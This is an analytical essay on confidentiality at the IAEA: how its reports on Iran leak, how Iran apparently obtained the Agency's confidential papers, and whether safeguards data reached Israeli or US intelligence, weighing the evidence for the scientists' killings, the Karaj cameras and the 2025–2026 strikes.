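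Papers that the Secretariat did not write leak in much the same way. Reuters saw an American draft resolution on Iran days before the June 2026 meeting, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. When the Board passed its resolution in November 2025, diplomats at the closed meeting told the news agency what had happened (L'Orient Today's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding answers and access from Iran* (2025)). This makes the missions the most likely source of the leaked reports too, although it does not rule out the Secretariat's staff.

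The Agency could make leaking harder by giving each mission a slightly different text, so that a published passage would identify its source, though a careful journalist could get around this by paraphrasing. It could also let delegates read reports only in a supervised room, but governments would then have to instruct their governors from handwritten notes. Publishing every report immediately would end the leaks, but Iran objects to publication without its consent even more than it objects to leaks.

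### More sensitive papers

Documents with fewer readers have also leaked. In August 2015 the Associated Press published what it described as a draft of a confidential arrangement between Iran and the Agency over Parchin, a military site near Tehran where the Agency suspected past explosives work relevant to a nuclear bomb. Under the draft, Iranians would take samples at the site themselves. The Agency had declined to give the arrangement to the US Congress, which was debating the nuclear deal that Iran had just reached with six world powers.

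Amano replied that suggesting he had handed inspections over to Iran misrepresented the Agency's work. He would not release the text because he considered himself legally bound to keep it confidential. Iranians did take the samples that September, under what he called the Agency's monitoring. The episode shows that secrecy can be awkward for an inspectorate, because Amano could dispute the press account but could not produce the document that would have settled the argument.

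In July 2016 the same news agency obtained Iran's long-term enrichment plan, which Iran had given to the IAEA under the deal. Iran planned to start replacing its old centrifuges with fewer but more powerful ones in about 2027, which would shorten the time it needed to make material for a bomb. Iranian officials blamed the Agency. The news agency attributed the document to a diplomat, and the governments that had negotiated the deal also knew the plan's terms, so the Agency was only one of several possible sources.

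The Agency's "comprehensive" report on Iran of May 2025 went to all member states and was far more damaging than a routine quarterly report. Reuters quoted it on 31 May, including the conclusion that three locations had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s (The Star's *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025)). Twelve days later the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The governors had the full report, so the leak probably changed public expectations of the vote more than the vote itself.

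### What the Director General says in public

Grossi's own remarks raise a different problem because their source is known. On 18 March 2026, during a visit to Washington, he said of the new Isfahan plant, "It is underground, but we haven't visited it yet." Iran's mission in Vienna called his comments on the location of nuclear material and facilities "deeply troubling" and warned that unauthorised disclosure of sensitive safeguards information could violate the Agency's obligations, according to *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*, a report by Iran International, a London-based broadcaster critical of the Iranian government.

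Grossi had little left to disclose about the nuclear material, because the Agency's February report, public since 4 March, had already placed the highly enriched uranium in the Isfahan tunnels. It is less clear whether he disclosed anything by calling the plant "underground". In the report, the Agency named the plant and wrote that it did not know its precise whereabouts, but did not describe it as underground. Grossi disclosed a small piece of safeguards information if he took that detail from Iran's declaration of June 2025, but not if he was repeating what diplomats believed or drawing an inference from satellite pictures. He has not said which it was, and Iran's mission, at least in Iran International's account, complained without identifying the passage it objected to.

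Grossi appears to recognise a limit on what he can disclose. After he signed an agreement with Iran in Cairo on how inspections might resume, he told the Board that "Being a safeguards implementing document, it is not a public one," and then described it in general terms (IAEA (2025)). But to get access to bombed sites, a Director General has to persuade governments and the public that access matters, and he can hardly do so without saying something about what is there.

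In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General, spoke of a "widespread impression" that Iran's stockpile remained where it had been before the 2025 war. Diplomats and journalists had been saying the same for months, but the remark carries more weight coming from the head of the inspectorate. At a press conference on 18 November he was more guarded, saying that without access the Agency could not say definitively where the material was. He declined to comment on the American reward for information (Javan Online's *گروسی*).

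## How did Iran come to hold the Agency's own confidential documents?

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2022 that Iranian officials had read confidential IAEA papers in the mid-2000s and planned their answers around them. In 2025 the Agency told its Board it had conclusive evidence that Iran, the government that complains most about leaks from the Agency, had been collecting its confidential documents. How Iran obtained them is still not public.

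### Papers from a Tehran archive

Norman and Rasmussen (2022) reported in *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* that Iranian military and nuclear officials obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006, which the officials said they got through "intelligence methods." The officials wrote notes on the reports and discussed how to respond to the Agency's investigations, including by falsifying company records and clearing sites before inspectors arrived. Their Journal story was based on files that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018.

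The Agency was then investigating whether Iran's nuclear programme, which Iran has always called peaceful, concealed work on a weapon. One of the papers concerned a heavy-water production site near Arak. Heavy water allows a reactor to run on unenriched uranium, and the used fuel from such a reactor contains plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. On 19 May 2004, three days before an inspection at Arak, Iran's intelligence service sent the paper to senior officials, including the defence minister, Ali Shamkhani. According to Ynet's *Iran used classified UN records to skirt scrutiny of nuclear program*, the paper contained detailed satellite images, evidence the Agency had gathered from open sources, and 18 questions the inspectors planned to ask.

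This paper set out the evidence behind the Agency's questions as well as the questions themselves, and Iranian officials received it through their own intelligence service. If Iran had only a list of questions, that would prove little, because the Agency sends states questions openly.

### Why it helps to know the questions

Inspectors often ask about things they already know, to test whether a state is being honest. A state that has seen the inspectors' file can pass this test and still conceal everything the file leaves out. David Albright, a former inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, made this point to the Journal and called the affair "a serious breach of IAEA internal security" (Israel Hayom's *Iran used confidential IAEA documents to mislead agency* (2022)).

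Suppose a state has ten facts it wants to hide and the inspectors know three of them. If the state admits five at random, it has a one in twelve chance of including all three. It must admit nine to raise that chance to 70%. If it has the inspectors' document, it can admit only those three and look candid. This advantage is still large even though real officials guess better than chance and good inspectors press for details that a prepared story may lack.

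Three days' notice of the questions also lets officials agree on one story. Inspectors learn a lot by asking a plant manager and a ministry official the same question when the two have not spoken to each other, but that works badly if both have already read the questions.

### The Gchine mine

The best-documented cover story concerns Gchine, a uranium mine near Bandar Abbas in southern Iran, with a mill that turns ore into yellowcake, a concentrate that is the starting material for enrichment. *Gchine Coverup Part 3* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) reconstructs the site's history from the Tehran files. By its account, the defence ministry built Gchine in secret from about 1999 as part of the Amad Plan, the codename for Iran's nuclear weapons programme, and hired a company called Kimia Maadan for the early design and construction. The company dissolved on 22 December 2001, and the military continued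 building.

In March 2003 Iran began to move the Gchine mine to its civilian nuclear body, the Atomic Energy Organization, on the orders of the Supreme National Security Council. Officials then needed a civilian history for a military project. According to a 2018 study by the Institute for Science and International Security, co-written by Olli Heinonen, the former head of the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, they considered several contractors and chose Kimia Maadan. Iran declared the mine to the IAEA on 21 May 2004, two days after its intelligence service circulated the Arak paper.

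Kimia Maadan had dissolved in 2001, so it could not have been building a mine for the Atomic Energy Organization until 2003, as this story had it. Anyone who noticed the date would ask who had really done the work. In about September 2004 Seyed Ali Hosseini Tash, a general in the Revolutionary Guards, warned Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of the Amad Plan, to expect the Agency's questions about Gchine, and told him to produce a "comprehensive scheme" that a senior policy committee would have to approve. Iran then prepared a record that gave 8 June 2003 as the date Kimia Maadan dissolved, almost eighteen months after the real date.

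In 2008 Iran gave the Agency the forged document and said that Kimia Maadan had run out of money and stopped work in June 2003, when its three-year contract ended. The Agency accepted the forgery, concluding that the content "is consistent with the information already available to the Agency." Checking for consistency is normally sensible, but it loses most of its value if the state has read some of the Agency's information. The Agency did not report until 2015 that Gchine had been a potential source of uranium for undeclared work in 2000–2003, which Albright and Burkhard regard as a partial correction.

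Gchine shows how much a state gains by preparing for a question. It is weaker evidence that Agency papers made the difference. Iran began to transfer the mine a year before the earliest Agency paper in the published accounts. Hosseini Tash's note, as Israel's prime minister read it out, expected the inspectors to ask "sooner or later", which sounds more like a shrewd guess than a question copied from their files. (The Jerusalem Post has the prime minister attributing the note to the then defence minister, so even the author is not quite settled.)

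Iran did not always need inside information to decide to clear a site. The Agency's May 2025 report dates the demolition at Lavisan-Shian to between December 2003 and March 2004, but the site had appeared in public sources since May 2003 (IAEA (2025)). Most of the buildings at Varamin were demolished in early 2004, and the Agency did not ask about them until 2019. Iran denies that it was hiding anything at either site. If it was, press reports and ordinary caution would have been reason enough to demolish the buildings.

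Jason Ditz, writing for the anti-interventionist website Antiwar.com, accepted that the papers gave Iran an advantage but called the cover-up a supposition (Ditz, in *Israel Claims Iran Used IAEA Documents to Cover Up Activity*). He is right that having the papers does not prove Iran used them. The Kimia Maadan record is good evidence of a cover-up, but it remains unproven that Iran used the Agency's papers to devise this particular lie.

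### Who supplied the evidence

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a storage building in Tehran and took more than 100,000 documents and files in one night. Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister, displayed some of them that April as proof that Iran had worked on a bomb. The Times of Israel's *Iran said to have utilized confidential IAEA papers to cover up* reports that The Wall Street Journal said it had seen the Agency papers through an intelligence service from a Middle Eastern country that opposes Iran's nuclear programme.

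The Journal did not name the country, but it was very likely Israel. Six days after the story, Naftali Bennett, then Israel's prime minister, published the same set of documents. His post linked to eight files in English and Persian, along with photographs (AFP's *Israel accuses Iran of stealing documents from UN nuclear watchdog* (2022)). In a video he held up what he called hundreds of pages stamped by Iran's intelligence ministry.

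Israel had reasons to publish then. Talks on reviving the 2015 nuclear deal, which Israel opposed, had stalled, and the Board was to meet a week later. Bennett called on the Board to send Iran a clear message. Israel also chose which papers to show from a very large collection, and readers cannot tell what the remaining files would add. A selection of genuine documents can still mislead if it omits, for example, a later note in which an official rejected a proposed cover story.

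Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, dismissed the accusation at Davos, saying that "the Zionists are spreading lies" (The Media Line's *Bennett Releases Nuclear Documents Stolen From Iran*). He did not address any particular document in that remark. The Agency and Iranian officials declined to comment to the Journal.

There is some support from outside Israel. An unnamed former IAEA official told the Journal that the Agency papers were authentic. This is the most direct check, though it comes from only one person. It also makes forgery less likely, since a forger would have needed real Agency documents to work from. Iran believes that Israel has access to the Agency's files, however, so it could answer that Israel planted the papers. Harvard's Belfer Center, which had partial access to the archive, concluded in 2019 that Iran's weapons work had gone further than people had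 thought. This supports the collection as a whole but does not show how Iran got the Agency's papers.

In 2020, two years before the Journal's story, Albright's institute published its finding that Iran had apparently falsified Kimia Maadan's dates (Institute for Science and International Security). It had compared the Persian documents on Gchine with official Iranian websites and the Agency's reports from the period. The evidence that the company's record was forged therefore goes beyond Bennett's eight files, although the institute's Persian documents also came from the archive.

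Physical evidence from inspections makes it harder to dismiss a document merely because Israel supplied it. Iran says that the Agency's case on several suspect sites depends entirely on information from Israel, but inspectors found particles of processed uranium in samples taken at Turquzabad in 2019 and at Varamin and Marivan in 2020. Iran attributes the contamination at Turquzabad and Varamin to sabotage, though it could not provide evidence of sabotage at Turquzabad when the Agency asked for it.

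### "Conclusive evidence"

In November 2024 the Board asked the Director General for a comprehensive assessment of Iran's past nuclear work, with "a full account of Iran's cooperation" (IAEA). The resulting report of 31 May 2025, GOV/2025/25, was leaked. It states in a single sentence, paragraph 60, that the Agency had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had actively collected and analysed highly confidential Agency documents, which raised serious concerns about Iran's spirit of collaboration and could undermine safeguards there.

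The paragraph gives no date, no number of documents and no explanation of how Iran obtained them. It comes at the end of a list of complaints about cooperation, after Iran's exclusion of experienced inspectors and the demolition of suspect sites. The report's overall assessment and summary do not mention the documents, and the resolution that four Western governments were preparing was based on other failings. This is a very brief treatment of what may be the most serious known loss of safeguards information, and the Agency presented it as a fault in Iran's conduct without discussing its own security.

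At a press conference on 9 June 2025, Grossi said that "this dates to a few years ago" and that the Agency had clearly determined that its documents were "in the hands of Iranian authorities, which is bad," Murphy reported for Reuters. He called this incompatible with the spirit of cooperation.

A journalist asked whether these were Iranian documents that Israel had seized and passed to the Agency. Grossi replied, "No. We received documents from member states, and also we have our own assessments". His answer rules out an Iranian origin for the papers, but it leaves open whether the Agency learned from the Tehran archive that Iran had them. Albright and Burkhard say that the Agency received the archive in 2018 or 2019, so in its finding the Agency may simply have accepted what the Journal reported. But "a few years ago" is an odd way to describe 2004, and Grossi may have meant a more recent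 collection. If so, Iran was reading Agency papers long after the period the Journal covered.

Iran replied within days, in a note dated 3 June 2025 that the Agency circulated as INFCIRC/1297. In paragraph 27, Iran objected to "slanderous language" that the Agency had used "without presenting any substantiated proof or document" (IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025)). It demanded that the Agency withdraw the accusation and said the matter would stay on Iran's agenda until then. Calling the accusation slanderous implies that it is false, but Iran did not plainly deny in that paragraph that it had the documents.

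The complaint about proof is fair, because the Agency has published none, though it may not be able to publish much without disclosing the documents or how it found out. But the accusation is also embarrassing for the Agency, which depends on states trusting it with secrets and gains little by announcing that a state under investigation has been reading its files. This makes the finding that Iran had the documents quite credible, and more credible than the Israeli account of what Iran did with them.

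### The missing route

No public evidence shows whether this was a breach or a leak. "Intelligence methods" could describe almost anything a spy service does, and there are at least four plausible routes:

- A member of the Agency's staff, or someone else with lawful access, gave the papers to Iran.
- Iran intercepted them in transit, for example on a fax line or in an email.
- Iran got a copy from a member state's mission or ministry.
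- Iranian agents copied papers or computer files that inspectors had brought into the country.

The Arak paper is less likely to have come from a member state's copy, because a set of questions for a coming inspection normally has far fewer readers than a Board report and there is little reason to send it to diplomats. Senior officials had the paper three days before the inspection, so Iran had a way of getting new documents quickly. An insider would explain this, as would a search of the inspectors' luggage if some of the team had already arrived in Iran, but a single theft of old files would not. The published accounts do not show which of these explanations is correct.

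Press accounts in 2011 described suspicions that Iranians had tampered with inspectors' phones and laptops during visits. These suspicions do not appear to have been publicly confirmed. Tampering in 2011 could not explain the papers Iran held in 2004, but it could explain later collection of the kind Grossi's remark suggests. Inspectors' devices are an obvious target because the host state usually knows where inspectors are staying and when they will be out.

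The number of Agency documents Iran had is just as uncertain. Bennett's hundreds of pages included Iran's own records and notes, so they don't show how many came from the Agency. It is also unclear how many of the Agency documents concerned Iran alone. If Iran has read third-party information, the governments that supplied it would want to know.

The Agency does not appear to have said publicly whether it identified the source. Its confidentiality regime requires procedures for alleged breaches, so it presumably held an inquiry. If an insider passed on the documents in the mid-2000s, that person has very likely left by now. If Iran intercepted messages or copied devices, encryption and better field security may now prevent this. The Agency might have told member states in confidence how Iran got the documents, but the public record does not show whether the source still exists.

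## Is there evidence that safeguards data reached hostile intelligence services?

Iran's most serious accusation against the Agency is that its confidential data has gone to Israel and the United States, which have both bombed Iranian nuclear plants. On 5 November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had become an "obedient agent" of Iran's adversaries by giving them sensitive information. Even Al-Ahed News' *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran’s Adversaries*, a sympathetic account from an outlet of the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, includes no evidence from him.

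Iranian officials and media have also made more specific claims about murdered scientists, a haul of Israeli documents, cameras at a workshop and the choice of bombing targets. None is proven, though some are much weaker than others.

### Iran's best argument

No published document shows that safeguards data reached a hostile intelligence service, so Iran's best argument is that its enemies had the motive and opportunity to obtain it. The Agency held building layouts, uranium quantities and names that those enemies wanted. Israel openly attacked Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025, and outsiders widely believe it killed Iranian nuclear scientists before that. Hackers have broken into an Agency server, and restricted reports reach the press within hours. The Agency also says Iran collected highly confidential Agency documents. If Iran could do that, a richer intelligence service probably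 could too, and spies have used international inspectorates before.

Agency officials also deal regularly with these governments. The Jerusalem Post reports that Amano received documents from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in mid-2018. An Iranian official can reasonably wonder whether the agency also passed information to Mossad.

All this makes it plausible that some foreign service has read Agency files on Iran. But Iran usually alleges more. Calling Grossi an agent means that he hands over information on purpose, whereas a spy on his staff or a hacker could take it without his knowledge. Iranian statements often don't distinguish between these possibilities, although proof of a hack would not prove collusion.

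Israel and the United States can also get some safeguards information without spying, because both are members of the Agency and their diplomats can read the reports on Iran that go to all members. Anyone alleging a secret transfer therefore has to point to something those reports left out.

### The names of the killed scientists

In June 2025 Fars, a semi-official Iranian news agency, referred to earlier reports that the names of Iranian nuclear scientists had been disclosed through the IAEA and that several of them were killed as a result. The version of the Fars report on Iran Front Page, an English-language Iranian site, includes no document and does not identify the scientists.

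The accusation is much older. A bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a manager at the Natanz enrichment plant, in January 2012. Days later, Iran's deputy ambassador to the United Nations, Eshagh al-Habib, told the Security Council that he strongly suspected the killers had used the Council's sanctions list and the Agency's interviews with Iranian scientists. Part of this claim can be checked because the sanctions list is public. Resolution 1747, adopted on 24 March 2007, named people whose assets states had to freeze for their part in Iran's nuclear or missile work.

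| Scientist | Attack | On the 2007 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Masoud Ali-Mohammadi | Died in a bombing, 12 January 2010 | No |
| Majid Shahriari | Died in a bombing, 29 November 2010 | No |
| Fereydoon Abbasi | Survived a bombing, 29 November 2010; died in Israel's strikes of June 2025 | Yes |
| Darioush Rezaeinejad | Died in a shooting, 23 July 2011 | No |
| Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Died in a bombing, 11 January 2012 | No |
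| Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Died in an ambush, 27 November 2020 | Yes |

(Some Iranian accounts add Ardeshir Hosseinpour, who died in January 2007, but the cause of his death is disputed.)

The names of Abbasi and Fakhrizadeh were public almost three years before the first of these attacks. Iran does have a small point about Fakhrizadeh, because his entry on the list mentioned that the Agency had asked to interview him and that Iran had refused. That detail of the Agency's dealings with Iran probably became public through the Agency's reports to the Board. However, the governments that drafted the resolution chose the names, and they had their own intelligence on him.

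The list does not explain the other four. Ali-Mohammadi and Shahriari were university physicists who published under their own names, so they were easy to find, but their papers would not show whether they did secret work. Ahmadi Roshan's case best supports Iran's position. He worked at a plant that inspectors visited regularly, and Iran said he had met some of them shortly before his death. But he also handled purchasing for the plant, and foreign services very closely watched Iran's attempts to buy parts abroad, so they could have got his name from a supplier.

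An assassin also needs much more than a name. Ahmadi Roshan died in Tehran's morning traffic after a motorcyclist stuck a magnetic bomb to his car. The killers had to know his car, his route and the hour he would be travelling, which an inspector's file on Natanz would not normally contain. They must have had people watching him in Tehran, and those people could also have found out who worked at Natanz.

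Israel's seizure of the Tehran archive in January 2018 came too late to explain the deaths of 2010 to 2012, but it is relevant to Fakhrizadeh's. That April, two and a half years before the ambush, Netanyahu showed Fakhrizadeh's picture on television and told viewers to remember his name. Israel also passed archive material to the Agency, so by 2018 information about Fakhrizadeh was probably going from Israel to the Agency, even if it had gone the other way earlier.

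A leak from the IAEA is not needed to explain how the attackers identified Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi. Nobody has shown publicly how the killers chose the other four, and a leak remains one possibility among several. The IAEA does not appear to have disclosed which of its staff knew those names.

### What Iran published on 12 June 2025

On 7 June 2025 Iranian state television said that the country's spies had taken Israeli nuclear documents. Intelligence Minister Esmail Khatib said there were thousands of pages and promised to publish them soon. According to Iran Front Page, the Fars news agency then claimed, in connection with the documents, that Iran's official and confidential letters to the IAEA had reached Israeli spy agencies through covert channels.

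The letters would be serious evidence if anyone could see them, but the outlet IranView24 published much less overnight before 12 June. *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, a JNS report first published by the newspaper Israel Hayom, describes two items.

The older item is a request from Israel, from about 2016, for a meeting with Grossi. It was addressed to him as chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states that agree on which nuclear goods to withhold from whom. He did not become Director General of the IAEA until late 2019. The request mentioned "recent developments", which Iranian media took to mean an Iranian missile test. An ambassador asking to see the chair of an export-control body about a missile test is ordinary diplomacy, and Grossi had no access to safeguards files in that role.

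The other item is an email exchange in which Merav Zafary-Odiz, a former Israeli envoy to the Agency, and someone at the University of Washington planned a panel discussion for 17 November 2020. According to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, the suggested subject was the future of nuclear proliferation in the Middle East, and one email proposed a format in which "we can avoid directly addressing Israel's nuclear program". Zafary-Odiz replied that it would be uncomfortable to sit beside an academic discussing that programme while she ignored it.

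IranView24 claimed that her correspondent, "Ali", represented the Agency. JNS calls this unsubstantiated, and Ali's emails read like a university organiser's. If Ali did work for the Agency, the emails would show that one of its staff had helped arrange a public talk.

The Jerusalem Post describes the rest as public records of Grossi's visits to Israel, letters arranging routine consultations between him and Zafary-Odiz, and her private emails in support of Israeli positions. None of the three newspapers describes a letter from Iran, an inspection result, a plant drawing or a list of scientists, so by their accounts the batch contained no safeguards information.

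All three lean towards Israel, so their verdict that the files were harmless is not neutral. But they were describing documents that Iran had chosen to release, and Iran had good reason to release the strongest ones first. The Board was due to vote that day on whether Iran had broken its obligations, and a confidential Iranian letter from an Israeli file would have embarrassed the Agency just before the vote. Khatib's service may have held back better documents to protect a source, and nobody outside Iran can assess those.

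Three days earlier, Grossi had told reporters that the Agency had received no official communication about the haul, and that the material "seems to refer to Soreq", an Israeli research centre that the Agency inspects (Israel does not let it into Dimona). He did not explain how he knew, according to an Associated Press story published by The New Arab, *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*. If he was right, Iran stole Israeli secrets, and the episode is little evidence about whether Israel obtained Iranian ones.

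Even a genuine Iranian letter in an Israeli file would not by itself support Fars's claim. Iran often asks the Agency to circulate its letters to all members, including Israel, as it did with its long complaint of February 2021. The Director General also quotes Iranian letters in his reports to the Board. To support the claim, Iran would have to produce a letter that neither it nor the Agency had circulated, and show that Israel had not copied it in Tehran.

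### The cameras at Karaj

On 23 June 2021 a drone reportedly struck a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that makes centrifuge parts. Iran blamed Israel. The IAEA had four cameras inside to check that nobody was diverting parts to an undeclared plant. The attack destroyed one camera and badly damaged another, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA says its equipment in Iran was damaged in blast*.

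Iran then removed all four cameras and refused to let the Agency replace them. On 28 October, Iran wrote that its security services and judiciary were investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras (IAEA, 2021). Iran suspected that a foreign power had hacked them.

An Agency camera of this kind takes pictures at intervals and stores them inside a sealed housing. It encrypts and digitally signs each picture, so an outsider who opens the housing cannot read the pictures and cannot alter them without the Agency noticing. This protection exists mainly because a state under inspection might want to replace the recording with a more innocent one.

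The camera recordings at Karaj had additional protection. Iran had been restricting inspections since February 2021 in protest at American sanctions, and under a special arrangement the cameras kept recording while the data stayed in Iran. According to the same IAEA report, the storage media were to be kept under both Agency and Iranian seals. The Agency could not view the recordings until the parties revived the 2015 nuclear deal.

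For the four months before the attack, therefore, nobody at the IAEA in Vienna had Karaj footage to pass on. An attacker who wanted pictures from the cameras would have had to fit one with a hidden transmitter or physically reach it inside a guarded Iranian workshop. The pictures would have shown machine tools. A drone operator needs to know where the building is and perhaps which hall matters, and anyone able to reach the cameras would already have known both.

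The Agency's November report said that the Director General "categorically rejects" the idea that its cameras had helped any third party attack an Iranian nuclear site (The New Arab, *IAEA denies its cameras had role in Iran nuclear site attack*, 2021). At a press conference on 17 December, Grossi held up a sample camera and called the idea "absurd" (Khera, *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data*, 2021). He also said that the cameras "cannot be tampered with". That was too strong, since a determined intelligence service with time and physical access can tamper with any device, and the Agency's own use of seals implies that tampering is possible. The custody of the recordings is a better defence against the allegation.

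Iran had another reason to keep inspectors out of Karaj. *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the workshop resumed work in August and had since made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges. When Iran started a chain of 166 such machines at its Fordow plant in December, Grossi said it was a "logical conclusion" that they came from Karaj. With no cameras running, the Agency could not tell how many more parts there were. Iran cited its investigation to justify this gap. The investigation was therefore convenient for Iran, though that doesn't prove it was a pretext.

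The dispute ended in a compromise on 15 December, after Washington threatened to call a special Board meeting. The Agency agreed to lend Iran a sample camera, with technical information, for its security and judicial officials to examine on 19 December while inspectors watched. It would then reinstall cameras at Karaj by the end of the month. The Iran Primer's *Iran and IAEA Reach Compromise on Karaj* (2021) reproduces the terms. Iran International's *IAEA Has Doubts That Iran Surveillance Camera's Footage Vanished* quotes Grossi as saying that other countries also routinely check new cameras before installation. The new cameras were reportedly in place by early January.

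*Iran allows IAEA to install new cameras at Karaj nuclear site* (Daily Sabah, 2021) reports that an Iranian outlet close to the Supreme National Security Council attributed Iran's change of mind about the cameras to the completion of judicial and security checks. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the same outlet also cited the Agency's condemnation of the sabotage. Iran does not appear to have published any finding that the cameras had helped the attackers. It is hard to believe that its security services would have let the Agency's cameras back in if they had reached that conclusion, even under diplomatic pressure.

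It remains unclear what happened to the destroyed camera's storage unit, which was missing when Iran finally showed the Agency the removed cameras on 4 September 2021. In Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021), an unnamed Iranian official said the attack had destroyed it and asked why the Agency did not use its capabilities to prevent such sabotage. Grossi doubted that it had simply vanished. Iran had held the wreckage for over two months, so only Iran could have preserved any evidence of hacking the unit may have held.

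### Did inspection data guide the bombs?

Iran's formal protests of June 2025 do not claim that the IAEA gave inspection data to Israel or the United States. Eslami wrote to Grossi on 13, 19, 21 and 22 June, as Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA circulated the letters on 4 July as INFCIRC/1301. Eslami accused Grossi of ignoring repeated warnings, called his slowness to condemn the attacks a kind of consent that made him an "accomplice", and wrote of his "illegal participation in these aggressions." He also complained about Grossi's public remark that "very, very destructive force" would be needed to affect Iran's facilities.

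That omission counts against the later charge. A government that believed its declarations had guided the bombers would have had strong reason to say so in its formal protest that same week. It might have found out afterwards, but Eslami reported no such discovery to RT in November 2026. The Agency had not immediately responded to his accusation, according to CNC TV Granma's *Irán acusa a la OIEA de compartir información con sus adversarios* (2026).

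Eslami may also mean something milder than it sounds. In February 2023, after a confidential report leaked about a change Iran had made to its enrichment machines at Fordow, he said in very similar words that the Agency was giving information on Iran's programme to opponents of the talks on reviving the nuclear deal (Iran Front Page's *Iran Says IAEA Has Given Its Nuclear Information To JCPOA Opponents*). If "passing information" includes someone showing a journalist the restricted reports that all members receive, he is describing a familiar problem, and he is right that Iran's enemies benefit.

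#### What a strike planner needs

A planner preparing to bomb an enrichment plant has to know its location, depth and structural strength, what is inside, and which entrances, air shafts and power lines keep it running. After the attack, the planner wants to know whether the bombs worked.

The attackers would hardly have needed the Agency to locate their targets in June 2025. Eslami's letters list these as the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, the processing site at Isfahan, and the heavy-water reactor at Khondab with the production plant beside it. All these locations had been public for years, and commercial satellites photograph them regularly. Western leaders publicly revealed Fordow in September 2009, days after Iran had told the Agency about it, and their intelligence services had been watching the site before that.

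The Agency's files could have been more useful for learning the layout of Iran's plants. Iran declares the design of each plant and inspectors check the drawings on site, so the files would show the finished layout better than a satellite could. Israel had another source for Fordow, though. The archive it took in 2018 included construction plans from when the site was a secret military project, some of which Albright's institute has published. Those plans were old, so an up-to-date layout would still have been useful, but it is unknown whether anyone obtained one from the Agency.

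The IAEA's quarterly reports gave every member state the number of centrifuge cascades running at each plant, so American and Israeli planners could read it lawfully.

The opening attack on 13 June also killed senior military officers and scientists. Safeguards files would not have shown where to find a general, so Israel had very good sources in Iran that were unrelated to inspections. Those sources could presumably report on buildings too.

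The clearest test of Iran's claim involves the new Isfahan enrichment plant, whose exact location the Agency still did not know in November 2026. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June 2025, but the bombing began that day and stopped them from going. An attacker relying on the inspectorate for targets would have done better to wait until after the visit, though the timing could well look sinister in Tehran. Because Israel had plenty of other reasons not to wait, this is only moderate evidence against the claim.

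#### February 2026

The IAEA had almost no fresh data that could have been passed on for the second war. According to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), Grossi told the Board on 18 November 2026 that Iran had provided no information about its declared nuclear material and facilities, or access to them, since the war of June 2025. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power plant.

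The strikes that began on 28 February killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other top officials, and hit Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, missile and drone sites and military airfields (Associated Press, 13 November, carried by the Indian newspaper Daily Excelsior). Inspectors do not visit such places. The attackers later targeted nuclear facilities too. Older Agency drawings of these might still have been useful, but the attackers had already studied the same sites for the previous campaign.

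Governments also share intelligence on suspected nuclear sites directly with each other. In July 2026 Mossad's new director, Roman Gofman, gave American officials information on a mountain near Natanz known as Pickaxe, where Iran may have been keeping centrifuges, according to a CNN report relayed by the Russian news site Vesti.ru. Iran's foreign ministry denies that there is a nuclear facility there. Trump threatened in the autumn to bomb the site.

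The United States is also openly trying to buy information. The $20 million reward that Iran complained about covers tips on Iranian nuclear sites, equipment, personnel and their movements. In a letter of 10 November, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi warned that this could encourage espionage and endanger scientists, and asked Grossi to protect the data inspectors had collected (EconoTimes' *Iran Asks U.N. and IAEA to Condemn U.S. Nuclear Reward Offer* (2026)). He wrote five days after Eslami's interview, and his request is hard to reconcile with the belief that Grossi was already giving the data away. The offer also suggests that Washington lacks current information. A spy in Vienna could not supply much of it, because the Agency has been shut out too.

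#### After the bombs

Iran's worry about future inspections is better founded. In August 2026 Eslami said Washington and Israel were pressing for inspectors to visit the damaged plants because "They want to see what happened to these sites" (UNN's *The head of Iran’s nuclear program accused the US and Israel*). Tehran has argued more generally that wartime inspections would gather intelligence for further attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*.

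Safeguards data can reach a hostile state without collusion. An inspector might enter a tunnel at Isfahan and find the uranium containers intact. He would report this, as his job requires, and the Director General would inform the Board, which has asked for the location and quantity of the material. The United States sits on the Board, so it would learn, through authorised disclosures alone, that the uranium survived its bombing and roughly where it is. The same report might reassure Washington that the uranium has not gone to a bomb workshop, and so prevent a strike. But Iran cannot know in advance, and the Agency cannot guarantee, how its enemies will use the information.

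### Why the charge is so hard to settle

The IAEA lawfully receives intelligence from governments, and from the outside this looks much like the Agency passing intelligence to them. When an American or Israeli official brings a satellite picture or a stolen document to Vienna, Agency analysts have to ask where it came from and what it shows. A careful official can learn something from their questions. If the analysts ask a great deal about one building and ignore another, the official can guess what they already know. This can happen without anyone handing over a file or intending to reveal anything.

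When the IAEA asks Iran about a site that a hostile intelligence service suspects, Iran sees that service's suspicion in the question. If the site later burns, it may look as though the Agency had identified it as a target. Israel knew about the warehouse at Turquzabad, for example, before the Agency did. Netanyahu named it before the UN General Assembly in September 2018, and inspectors took samples there the following year.

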